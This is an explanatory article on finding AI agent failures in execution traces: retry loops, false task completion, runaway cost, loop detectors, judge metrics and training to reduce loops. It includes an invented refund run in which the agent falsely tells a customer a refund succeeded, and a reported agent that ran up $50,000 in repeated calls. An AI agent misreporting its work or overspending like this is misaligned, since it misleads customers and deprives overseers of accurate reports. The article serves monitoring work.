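# Failures of AI agents that show in the trace: retry loops, false task completion and hidden cost

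## What a trace records and what a judge reads

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, lists the types that companies now deploy at scale: coding agents, research agents, conversational agents for work such as customer support, and agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard.

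An agent can fail in ways its final message does not reveal. It may repeat the same broken request for an hour, skip a check its instructions required, or spend ten times what the job needed and still give an acceptable answer. It may also report work it never did. Evidence of these failures is usually in the stored record of the run, but the common ways of checking an agent vary widely in how much of that record they use, and some use none.

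### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is one request to an outside program, for example to run a search, write to a database or execute a shell command. If the output is a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the result (the observation) to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user.

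That stopping rule does not test the work. A sentence like "I added the architecture.md you asked for", Bolin's example, ends the turn even if the file does not exist. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that can end its run by announcing a booking, though success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The end state is the condition of the database, files or other surroundings when the run stops.

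The prompt grows at every step because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. If the opening prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the model reads *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls, so in a long run the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that when caching lets the provider reuse its work on the repeated part, the amount of computation grows only linearly.

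Long runs can also approach the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the earlier items with a shorter version. The model may therefore be working from this shorter version at a late step, in which case someone who reads the complete record afterwards sees more than the model did at that step.

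### How software stores a run

A run's trajectory is its ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and observations. A trace is the stored record of that trajectory, plus metadata such as times, token counts and errors. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, and its documentation page *Traces* describes a trace as made up of spans. A span covers one unit of work and has a start time, an end time, a status and named attributes. It also carries the identifiers of its trace and its parent span, so that software can rebuild the whole run as a tree.

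For an agent the tree is simple. Sentry's *Manual instrumentation*, a setup guide for one monitoring product, shows a parent span for the whole run, `invoke_agent`. Beneath it, `chat` spans for the model calls alternate with `execute_tool` spans for the tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* fixes the names of the attributes inside. A handful of fields do most of the work in finding failures:

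| Field | Name in the conventions | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments of the tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Only if the operator opts in |
| Observation | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if the operator opts in and the call succeeded |
| Error status | span status, `error.type` | `error.type` only when the operation ends in an error |
| Start and end time | `start_time`, `end_time` | On every span |
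| Tokens read and written | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Stop reason of a model call | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended |

To tell whether the agent did its job, a reader most needs the arguments and observations, but software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions leaves them out by default because they are bulky and often sensitive. For production systems with those concerns, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span. An investigator with only the default fields could see that a payment tool ran four times and failed each time, but not the amount or which order the payment was for.

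The stop reason and the error status do not show whether the agent completed its task. A stop reason of `stop` means that the model finished its message, and `length` means that it reached a token limit. A span without an error means only that the operation completed, so a tool that returns the text "refund refused" in an otherwise normal response can produce a span with no error.

The names may still change. The project moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that they were still marked as in development on August 21 and had no official release. Wang, writing for a company that sells a gateway for model traffic, also warns that a trace covers only the layers that someone has instrumented. A gateway between the agent and its model provider can log every model call that passes through it and still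 miss a tool that runs on the agent's machine.

### An invented example: the refund that did not happen

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent that the lamp in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for the $84 back. The agent calls the payment tool, which times out after 30 seconds. The agent repeats the identical call three times. Two of the repeats also time out, and the last returns a server error. The agent then tells the customer that the refund is complete and will reach their card within five days. No money has moved. The shop, the run and every figure here are invented, and the trace, with content recording switched on, would look like this:

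| Span | Start–end (seconds) | Content | Error | Tokens in / out | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 0.0–99.2 | whole run | none | 6,900 / 240 | |
| `chat` | 0.0–1.8 | requests refund | none | 1,200 / 45 | tool call |
| `execute_tool` | 1.8–31.8 | order 1182, $84 | timeout | | |
| `chat` | 31.8–33.4 | requests refund | none | 1,290 / 45 | tool call |
| `execute_tool` | 33.4–63.4 | order 1182, $84 | timeout | | |
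| `chat` | 63.4–65.0 | requests refund | none | 1,380 / 45 | tool call |
| `execute_tool` | 65.0–95.0 | order 1182, $84 | timeout | | |
| `chat` | 95.0–96.6 | requests refund | none | 1,470 / 45 | tool call |
| `execute_tool` | 96.6–97.0 | order 1182, $84 | 500 (server error) | | |
| `chat` | 97.0–99.2 | "Your refund of $84 is complete" | none | 1,560 / 60 | stop |

This run is a loop because the agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same observation. It is also a false success, a failed run in which the agent says the task is done. If the agent had reported that the payment system was down and the refund had not gone through, the run would have been an honest failure.

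The agent spent 90 of the 99 seconds waiting for calls that timed out. If the first call had worked, the agent would have needed only two model calls and about 2,500 input tokens. The span for the whole run shows no error because the loop ended normally, with a message to the user. A dashboard that counted failures from that span alone would not count this run as a failure.

### What each reader gets

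A reply-only judge is a language model that assesses the run from the user's request and the agent's final reply. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, includes such a judge, called "trace-blind", which decides from the question and answer whether the answer is correct. For the refund, the judge reads only a request for $84 and a confirmation of the same amount. It could fail the run only by distrusting confirmations in general, and it would then fail runs with truthful confirmations too.

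A judge with the transcript but no metadata has far more evidence to use. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests ways of judging agents, one prompt gives the judge the task instruction and the trajectory, tells it to look for errors and inconsistencies, and asks it to answer true or false on whether the agent completed the task. The refund transcript contains four identical calls, three timeouts, a server error and then a claim of success. A step judge, which is told to check each step of the trajectory, should find the contradiction. Without metadata, though, the judge cannot tell whether the failed calls took two seconds or ninety, or what the run cost. It also depends on the opt-in fields, because without the tool results and errors the transcript shows only four calls and a confirmation, and a charitable reader could suppose that the fourth call worked.

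Some judges assess a run step by step, either while it is still going or as if it were. The judge in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, assesses one model call at a time and gets only the information the agent had at that step. Such a judge could flag the false confirmation before the customer received it. It would have no reason to object to the first payment call, because that call would not yet have failed.

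An outcome check is a program that tests the end state or the final output. Here, one database query shows that order 1182 has no refund, so the run fails. The query doesn't check what the agent told the customer, so the false success and the honest failure get the same mark, even though only the false success misleads the customer.

The wording of the query also matters, because after a timeout the caller doesn't know whether the request went through. If the payment company had processed two of the timed-out calls, a query that checks only whether a refund exists would pass a run that refunded the customer twice.

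Programs can test the trace too. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a practitioner's guide, advises separate checks on the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the resulting state. The invented refund agent would pass the first two checks and fail the last two. Separate checks are worth the effort because a valid call can still fail. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent requires a call to the refund tool for an amount of at most 100, and all four of the invented agent's calls met that rule. The sample also requires the database to show a processed refund, and the invented run would fail that requirement.

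A person with the full trace can see all of this and the timing. Three calls that each end at exactly 30 seconds point to a time limit in the shop's software and a payment service that was not answering. That fault is outside the model and probably affected other customers in the same hour. However, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRAIL* that reading long traces by hand does not scale with the number and complexity of agent runs. They assembled 148 agent traces containing 1,987 spans and had four annotators with expertise in software engineering and log debugging mark the errors and sort them by type.

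### Why teams use language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's run or answer, costs much less than an expert's time. It is still more expensive than code, according to Anthropic's comparison of the options, so price alone would not explain its popularity. The judge also needs no reference answer, so nobody has to list in advance all the ways a support conversation can end well. It can also read prose, so a team can use it to check whether a reply was clear or whether the tool results support it.

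Code does badly at all of that, and it can reject good work that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in the τ2-bench benchmark after finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the test expected.

This flexibility also means that an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same run. To address this, *AgentLTL* samples each verdict five times and averages the results, which means paying for all five samples. Anthropic recommends calibrating judges against human experts. It describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading by hand to LLM judges that people periodically recalibrate.

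### How to measure a judge

Simple agreement is a poor measure because two raters can often agree by chance. *AgentLTL* compared a judge that read the full tool trace with the framework's own test of whether a trace supports the agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge called only 6.4% of answers supported, and the framework's test 20.9%. Two raters who said "no" that often at random would agree on about 75% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

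A judge can miss a faulty run or flag a sound one, and it is better to count these two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose a team has 100 recorded runs and knows that 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. Its judge flags 15 of the faulty runs and 12 of the sound ones, so it makes 5 mistakes of the first kind and 12 of the second.

- **Recall** is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
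- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sound runs that it flags: 12 out of 80, or 15%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty: 15 out of 27, or about 56%.

Precision falls when faults are rarer, even if the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the same judge reads 1,000 runs that include the same 20 faulty ones, it flags 15 faulty runs and 147 sound ones, and precision drops to 9%. A team that tests its judge on a collection rich in failures can therefore find that precision is much lower in production.

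Recall alone can't show whether a judge distinguishes faulty runs from sound ones, since a judge that flagged every run would score 100%. For this reason, *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on runs with planted faults, uses paired discrimination, the flag rate on the faulty versions minus the flag rate on the original sound runs.

Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so a team has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the detector ranks runs without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a random faulty run scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose three faulty runs score 9, 6 and 3, and four sound runs score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The faulty run scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of one faulty and one sound run, so the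 AUROC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a team will get at the threshold it picks. With an alarm at 6 or above, this detector catches two of the three faulty runs and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches the last faulty run but raises two false alarms.

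## Repeated tool calls that return nothing new

Loops are among the easiest failures to find in a trace, because a program can detect them by comparing steps, without knowing the task or whether the agent finished it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used such a comparison to measure how often agents loop, then turned the loops into training data. Most of its runs use Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns static coding problems into tasks the agent has to solve through tool calls. The paper repeated parts of the work with larger Qwen models, Llama and Google's Gemini.

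### The exact-repeat rule

The rule gives every step a signature that combines the tool call and the observation. Write *a*ₜ for the call at step *t* and *o*ₜ for what it returned. A function κ puts the call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments don't matter. The signature is then

*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

and step *t* is a repeat, or "looping action", if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The observations have to match byte for byte. A single looping action makes the whole run a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

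In one of the study's runs, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, starting from row 3, column 0, and gets back "3,0". After some useful work, it repeats the search twice and gets the same answer both times because it has not called the tool that marks the server as visited. The first search has a new signature and the other two match it, so the run contains two looping actions. The agent later marks the server as visited, and that call has a new signature, which ends the loop.

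The detector therefore needs the trace's opt-in fields, and it has to treat the error from a failed call as the result. In the invented refund run, the second and third payment calls count as looping actions because they repeat the first call and its timeout. The fourth does not count because it returns a server error, which is new.

### Retries, polling and other hard cases

*TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, defines loops differently, by comparing states of the environment. A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle becomes a loop only when the agent repeats it immediately, so the first pass doesn't count. On the server grid, where a search changes nothing, only the third search would count. An agent in a maze can back out of a dead end once without being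 counted as looping.

*TIDE* reports the share of actions that fall in loops, so its figures can't be compared directly with a share of runs. In FrozenLake, a small grid maze with holes, 32.0% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions were in loops, compared with 0.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On Android phone tasks, the share was 44.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model for operating screens.

A rule that can halt a live run has to be more cautious. According to the documentation page *agent stuck detector*, the open-source coding agent OpenHands treats a run as stuck after four identical pairs of action and observation in a row, or three identical actions that end in errors. The server-grid run would never meet either condition. The refund agent would be stopped at its third timeout if it wrote the same reasoning alongside each call, because OpenHands compares that text too.

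The table applies each definition to cases where repetition may be sensible, or where a real loop may escape.

| Case | Chen and colleagues | *TIDE* | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temporary error, then success | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Several identical errors, then success | From the second error | From the second error | At the third error |
| Polling a job that keeps returning "running" | From the second reply | From the second reply | At the fourth reply |
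| Reworded query, same results | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Two calls in alternation, same results each time | From the third call | Second round trip, if the calls undo each other | After six rounds |
| Observation with a fresh timestamp | Missed | Missed in text; perhaps caught in screenshots | Missed |

The rule distinguishes a retry from a loop by the call's result, which the agent can't know beforehand. If a payment call times out and the second attempt works, the second attempt returned something new and counts as a retry. If success takes three attempts, the rule flags the second as a loop, though the agent was right to make it. Polling has the same problem. CodeGym largely avoids it because a static coding problem should not change while the agent waits, so the study's loop rates on CodeGym are more trustworthy than rates from the same rule would be on a production system with many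 slow jobs and unreliable services.

Some detectors ignore the tool's output. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares tool names and arguments over its last 20 calls, gives a warning when they repeat, and pauses for the user's approval if the repetition continues. It would flag a repeated progress check even if the results were 40%, 60% and 80%. A user at a terminal can probably tolerate that mistaken interruption.

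Timestamps cause the opposite mistake, since a repeated result looks new if its timestamp has changed. An earlier version of the OpenHands code avoided this for shell commands by ignoring the output and comparing only the command and its exit code, but then a job that is making progress looks stuck. Matching on similarity also has a drawback. When Chen and colleagues treated observations that were at least 90% similar as equal, they collected more training examples, but the model they trained on them solved 20.0% of its tasks instead of 25.9%. Removing the fields known to change before comparing is probably safer. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, describes a similar option for arguments in its *doom loop detection* documentation. Developers can name the fields that matter for each tool or exempt a particular call.

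Reworded queries are harder to catch than exact repeats, and a rule loose enough to flag them may not be useful. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned the same observation or differed only slightly. With the full history, these made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions, and they were more common in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed. This is unsurprising on CodeGym, where an agent searches a grid by changing one coordinate at a time. Near-duplicates may be less useful when an agent sends a search engine ten wordings of one question.

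### How shortened histories cause loops

Agents on long tasks often work from a shortened history, as Codex does. In the CodeGym experiments, the software keeps the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarises everything in between. With its full history, Qwen3-8B loops in 29.0% of runs. The rate rises to 51.0% when summarising starts at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. The model and the tasks are the same in each case, so the shorter history must be causing the increase.

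Summarising the history increases looping less in the Gemini models than the study's main comparison suggests. That comparison shows a 2.9-fold rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it compares only the runs long enough to need a summary with all the full-history runs, and longer runs have more chances to loop. On the 139 tasks where summarising took place, the loop rate was 33.1% without it and 61.9% with it, a 1.9-fold rise. Even this may be too high, because looping lengthens a run and so makes the task more likely to be among the 139. Across all 300 tasks, the rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B did not rise, at 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

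To find out why summaries matter, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each, one with the most recent call and its observation and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The versions differ only in the record, so this is good evidence that a missing record causes repeats. Repeating the call is reasonable when nothing in the prompt shows that it has happened. The size of the effect doesn't apply to ordinary runs, though, because the software there always keeps the latest call.

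Missing records can't explain the 29.0% of full-history runs that loop, either. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeat a call that is still in the prompt word for word, and another 32.1% repeat only calls that the software had summarised. So summarising seems to add loops to those that would happen anyway. A small chance of repetition at each step is enough to produce the loops that happen without summaries. If a model had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of twelve independent steps, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat.

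Adding a record of past actions to the summary did not stop the loops. Summaries with a ledger of the actions already tried had a loop rate of 62.7%, worse than ordinary summaries, and the rate with a trace of every executed call was 52.0%. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, however, one line in the summary stating the call and its result worked almost as well as the original record. The agent repeated the call 16.5% of the time with that line, 15.3% with the original record and 43.3% with no record. One possible reason for the difference is that the model leaves calls out when it writes its own ledger.

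In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, a different research group (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of effect with another model, MiniMax-M3, on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. At 590 points where the software summarised the history, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the recent history intact or the summary. At the first step, the summary raised the number of blocked or failed actions by 0.108 and the number of exact replays of earlier calls by 0.031. The increase in replays was larger at the second step.

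Most single summaries do little damage. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the agent to the end from 197 such points, nine times with the summary and nine times without. The summary made the rest of the run longer on average in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. Eleven summaries cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. An operator who looks only at average run length could easily miss these drops.

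It is less clear why a model repeats a call when it can still read the result. *TIDE* found that models' choices were less varied at looping steps than elsewhere, and interprets this as overconfidence. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated mechanical puzzle in which the agent must move several locked parts in the right order, and sometimes told it the opposite of what its action had done. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate was 2.85 times the 23.3% it achieved with true reports, and repeated sequences of three or more actions were about 26% less common. A false report still gives the model a new observation, which may lead it to try something else. However, this is a correlation in an old model, and adding randomness to the model's own choices did not help on CodeGym, where raising Qwen3-8B's temperature to 0.7 increased its loop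 rate to 63.3%.

### Looping runs fail more often

With summarised histories, all six models that Chen and colleagues compared failed more often in looping runs than in other runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%.

The Gemini percentages work out to 49 failures in 103 looping runs and 23 failures in 197 runs without loops. If the exact-repeat rule were used to flag failed tasks, it would catch 68% of the failures, but only 48% of the runs it flagged would be failures, and it would wrongly flag 24% of successful runs. An outcome check would pass the other 54 looping runs, and a judge that reads only the reply could not detect repeats in any of the 300 runs.

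Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap in failure rates between looping and loop-free runs. A hard task takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself, and is more likely to fail whether or not the agent loops. Looping also becomes more likely as a run goes on. In Qwen3-8B's summarised runs, 4.1% of the first five steps were looping actions, compared with 42.8% of steps 15 to 19. Comparing looping and loop-free runs of the same task would remove much of the effect of difficulty, but the failure rates combine results from different tasks.

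Some of the study's results also show success rising without a large drop in loops. The higher temperature that produced more loops raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%. Training only on examples from other benchmarks barely changed the loop rate, which ended at 55.3%, yet success rose to 31.3%.

### Why blocking the repeats is not enough

A blocker can refuse any call the agent has already made and return the old result with a warning. This avoids running the tool again, but the model still uses a turn to produce the call. With such a blocker, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell only from 57.3% to 46.7%, counting refused calls. Counting only calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%, which greatly overstates the blocker's benefit. The agent still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It took 14.71 steps per task instead of 15.00 and solved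 25.3% of tasks instead of 25.1%.

A strict blocker would also be harmful outside CodeGym. It would return the first "running" status for every later poll and the first timeout for every retry, so the agent could never detect that the job had finished or the service had recovered.

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies once a detector had found the agent stuck. Sending the model a reminder left the loop rate at 58.7%, and ending the run left it at 57.3%. The loop rate is a poor measure here because a run that sets off the detector has normally looped already, and nothing done afterwards can change that. The number of steps and the success rate are better measures. The reminder barely shortened the runs, to an average of 14.85 steps, and the success rate slipped to 23.7%. Ending the run saved about two steps but lowered the success rate by 3.4 points, so some of the stuck agents would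 have recovered.

Reminders did better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing pipelines with open models. They stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a hard limit on calls stopped the other two. The model tended to repeat a call because it didn't recognise that the task was complete, and the reminder made it write a summary. That is easier than finding the correct next step in an unfinished task. The 14 cases also come from only six sessions.

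### Training on the agent's own recoveries

DeLoop changes the model instead. It searches recorded runs for looping actions and pairs each one with the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server-grid run, the repeated search is the action to avoid and marking the server is the action to prefer. Each pair includes the history up to just before the repeat. If the agent never broke out of the loop, there is no pair. The method needs no correct answers, task scores or LLM judge.

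The training itself uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to make a model favour one output over another. Call the history *x*, the preferred action *y*⁺ and the looping action *y*⁻. For either action, let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of its probability given *x* under the model in training, minus the same quantity under the original model. Training reduces the loss

*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)])

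where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the looping one.

The model mostly learned what to avoid. In the training logs, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1. The preferred action still matters, because replacing it with a random action from the same history left 41.9% of runs looping. Training the model to imitate the preferred actions, without contrasting them with the looping ones, left 37.7% of runs looping.

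The results below are for CodeGym with histories summarised at 4,096 tokens. Each model trained on pairs from its own runs.

| Model | Loop rate, before → after | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.00 → 4.67 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.54 → 8.82 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.15 → 14.95 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
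| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.51 → 5.72 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether loops cause failure. Looping runs of Qwen3-8B failed about 17 points more often than loop-free ones. If loops caused that whole gap, cutting the loop rate by 51 points should have raised success by about nine points, but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. The close match is partly luck, because a success rate near 50% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about three points. Still, it fits the idea that a stronger model can use the steps saved by not looping, while a weaker one would have failed anyway. On the 164 tasks that the trained Qwen3-8B answers fastest, it solves 30.1% in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0.

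A low loop rate can also mean that the agent gives up early. One training run with a higher learning rate cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 0.7%, but the model then took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. The standard version also gives up early to some extent. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, the standard version submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. The preference pairs may encourage this, since in some of them the preferred action is a final answer rather than another search, and 82.6% of the pairs come from failed runs. Shorter runs don't account for the whole improvement, though, because looping actions also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% among steps 5 to 9 of the runs that got that far.

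The trained model also makes fewer useful repeats. Chen and colleagues tested 80 points where an earlier call had returned a different observation, so checking again was reasonable. The untrained model repeated the call 51.7% of the time and the trained one 36.1%. At points where the agent had looped, the rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%, so the trained model still repeats calls more often when there is a reason to. But teams whose agents poll slow jobs or retry unreliable services should measure both useful and looping repeats before adopting the method.

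A version with extra pairs from other benchmarks also reduced loops outside CodeGym. On 830 web-research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. On AppWorld, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

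## Loops that no limit stops

Training can make a model less likely to repeat itself, but it can't guarantee a run will end. Only the program around the model can do that, by capping the steps, time or money a run may use. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for places where no such cap applies. They confirmed 68 such places in 47 projects.

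They call the failure an infinite agentic loop. A feedback path is a route through the program where a model's output or a tool's result leads to another model call, tool call or agent run. Every agent has one, because the agent loop works this way. The path becomes a failure when it has no effective limit and can keep triggering actions that cost money or enlarge the agent's stored state, such as its message history.

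A loop is "infinite" if the code allows it to run forever, so a faulty agent may still finish most of its runs after a few rounds. The agent also doesn't have to repeat itself exactly. One that sent a search engine a new query every round would never trigger the exact-repeat rule, and it could keep running until somebody noticed the bill and stopped it.

### A loop that only the model can end

One of the 68 is in bisheng, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. Its developers wrote a wrapper, which is code that sits between an agent and its model so that the agent can call different providers in the same way. For models from the Chinese lab Moonshot, the wrapper contains a loop of its own:

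1. The wrapper sends the message history to the model and reads the stop reason that comes back.
2. If the model has requested a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history.
3. If the stop reason is `tool_calls`, or is missing, the wrapper goes back to step 1. Otherwise it passes the model's reply to the agent.

The loop ends only when the model writes its answer, normally after a few searches. The wrapper has no cap on rounds and no timeout, and every extra search makes the next prompt longer.

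The code also mishandles requests for tools other than web search. Such a request triggers a `break` statement that ends the inner loop over the tool requests but leaves the outer loop running. If it was the only request, the wrapper has added nothing to the history, so it sends the model the same prompt again. The outer loop would never end if the model always gave the same response to the same prompt.

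A step limit on an agent built on this wrapper would not help, because the agent's software counts each call to the wrapper as one step, however many calls the wrapper then makes to Moonshot. The trace could also mislead an investigator, because monitoring software attached outside the wrapper would record all those calls as one very slow model call. A gateway between the wrapper and Moonshot would log each call separately.

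### How the scanner checks for a limit

Most frameworks for building agents offer limits. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, for example, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. Searching a project for these settings would miss some loops that no limit stops and flag some projects that are safe. A project can set a limit that doesn't apply to the part that repeats, or set none and still be safe because of the framework's default.

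Hou and colleagues therefore built a scanner, IAL-Scan, that checks whether a limit covers the feedback path. It reads a project's Python code without running it and records loops, routing rules, calls to models and tools, changes to stored state, exits and limits. Much of the repetition in agent code doesn't look like a loop. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer registers steps and the connections between them, and the framework moves from one step to the next at run time. The scanner uses descriptions of how eight frameworks behave to fill in these hidden connections.

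The scanner then joins the parts into a graph and looks for groups in which a path leads from every node to every other, because execution can return to where it started only within such a group. At this stage it ignores exits and limits. In bisheng, the group includes the outer loop and the model call inside it. The scanner discards harmless cycles, such as code that reads a data stream or pages through a list of results.

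For each remaining cycle, the scanner identifies what decides whether to continue: a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. It notes bisheng's exit but doesn't treat it as a bound, because the exit depends on the model. A bound also has to apply to the whole path. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per attempt, and an evaluator sends its draft back until the draft is good enough. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so the total number of turns has no limit either.

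This process produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then processed a code extract for each candidate and rejected those it classified as harmless, leaving 74 findings.

### What the scan found and what it missed

Two of the study's researchers read the code behind all 74 findings and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The other six also had real feedback paths, but each had a limit that the scanner failed to connect to the path, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework default of three iterations.

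Retries without a cap were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). A project called LiteRAG calls a model for a plan until it gets one that it can read and accept. When it can't read a plan, it discards the error and calls the model again, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake will keep costing money. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no cap on attempts. A detector that compares tool calls would miss both loops, because the repeated step is a model call that leads to no tool call.

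The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues also ran Codex on each whole repository and GPT-5.5 on one file at a time. The two raised alerts at 239 places that the scanner had not reported, and seven of these were real. But this search covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, and Codex hit its time or error limit in 75 of them. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects, and the scanner can't analyse agents written in other languages or follow the inner workings of frameworks it doesn't know.

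The final filter, GPT-5.5, also gives inconsistent results. On three runs over the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. This variation makes it hard to tell how much the scanner's own coverage check contributes. Without that check, the scanner raised 70 alerts, of which 60 were real, the same counts as in the third run of the complete scanner. GPT-5.5 also considers limits when it filters, so it may duplicate much of that check. The requirement that a limit cover the path still follows from how the code runs, but this test does not show that the automated check improves the results.

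A confirmed finding means that reviewers read the code and found no strong bound, but it doesn't show how often the loop runs away in use. The bisheng wrapper might handle thousands of conversations without going beyond a few rounds. Production traces could show how many rounds each run took. Even a loop that rarely runs away by accident could be a security problem, because a malicious user might write a request that keeps the model asking for more searches.

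The study also does not cover agents that stop making progress in ways that cannot be detected from the code alone. For example, an agent capped at 1,000 steps would pass the scan but could still use every step without making progress.

### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

A runaway agent at a financial company shows how quickly the cost can grow. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on what Google's security teams observed in the field, describes the case. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the incident from that coverage in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The details below are Churchill's, so they are second-hand.

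The company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and write in its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked a field as empty. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and when the tool failed, it repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

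That is more than four calls a second, at an average of roughly $3.30 each. An agent that waits for a model's reply before making its next call would struggle to go that fast, so each attempt probably set off several calls, or many attempts ran at once. Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of calls. If so, the agent may have taken far fewer than 15,000 steps, and a limit on steps would have allowed more spending than its developers expected. Without the trace, we also cannot tell whether the agent repeated the same call or changed its correction each time.

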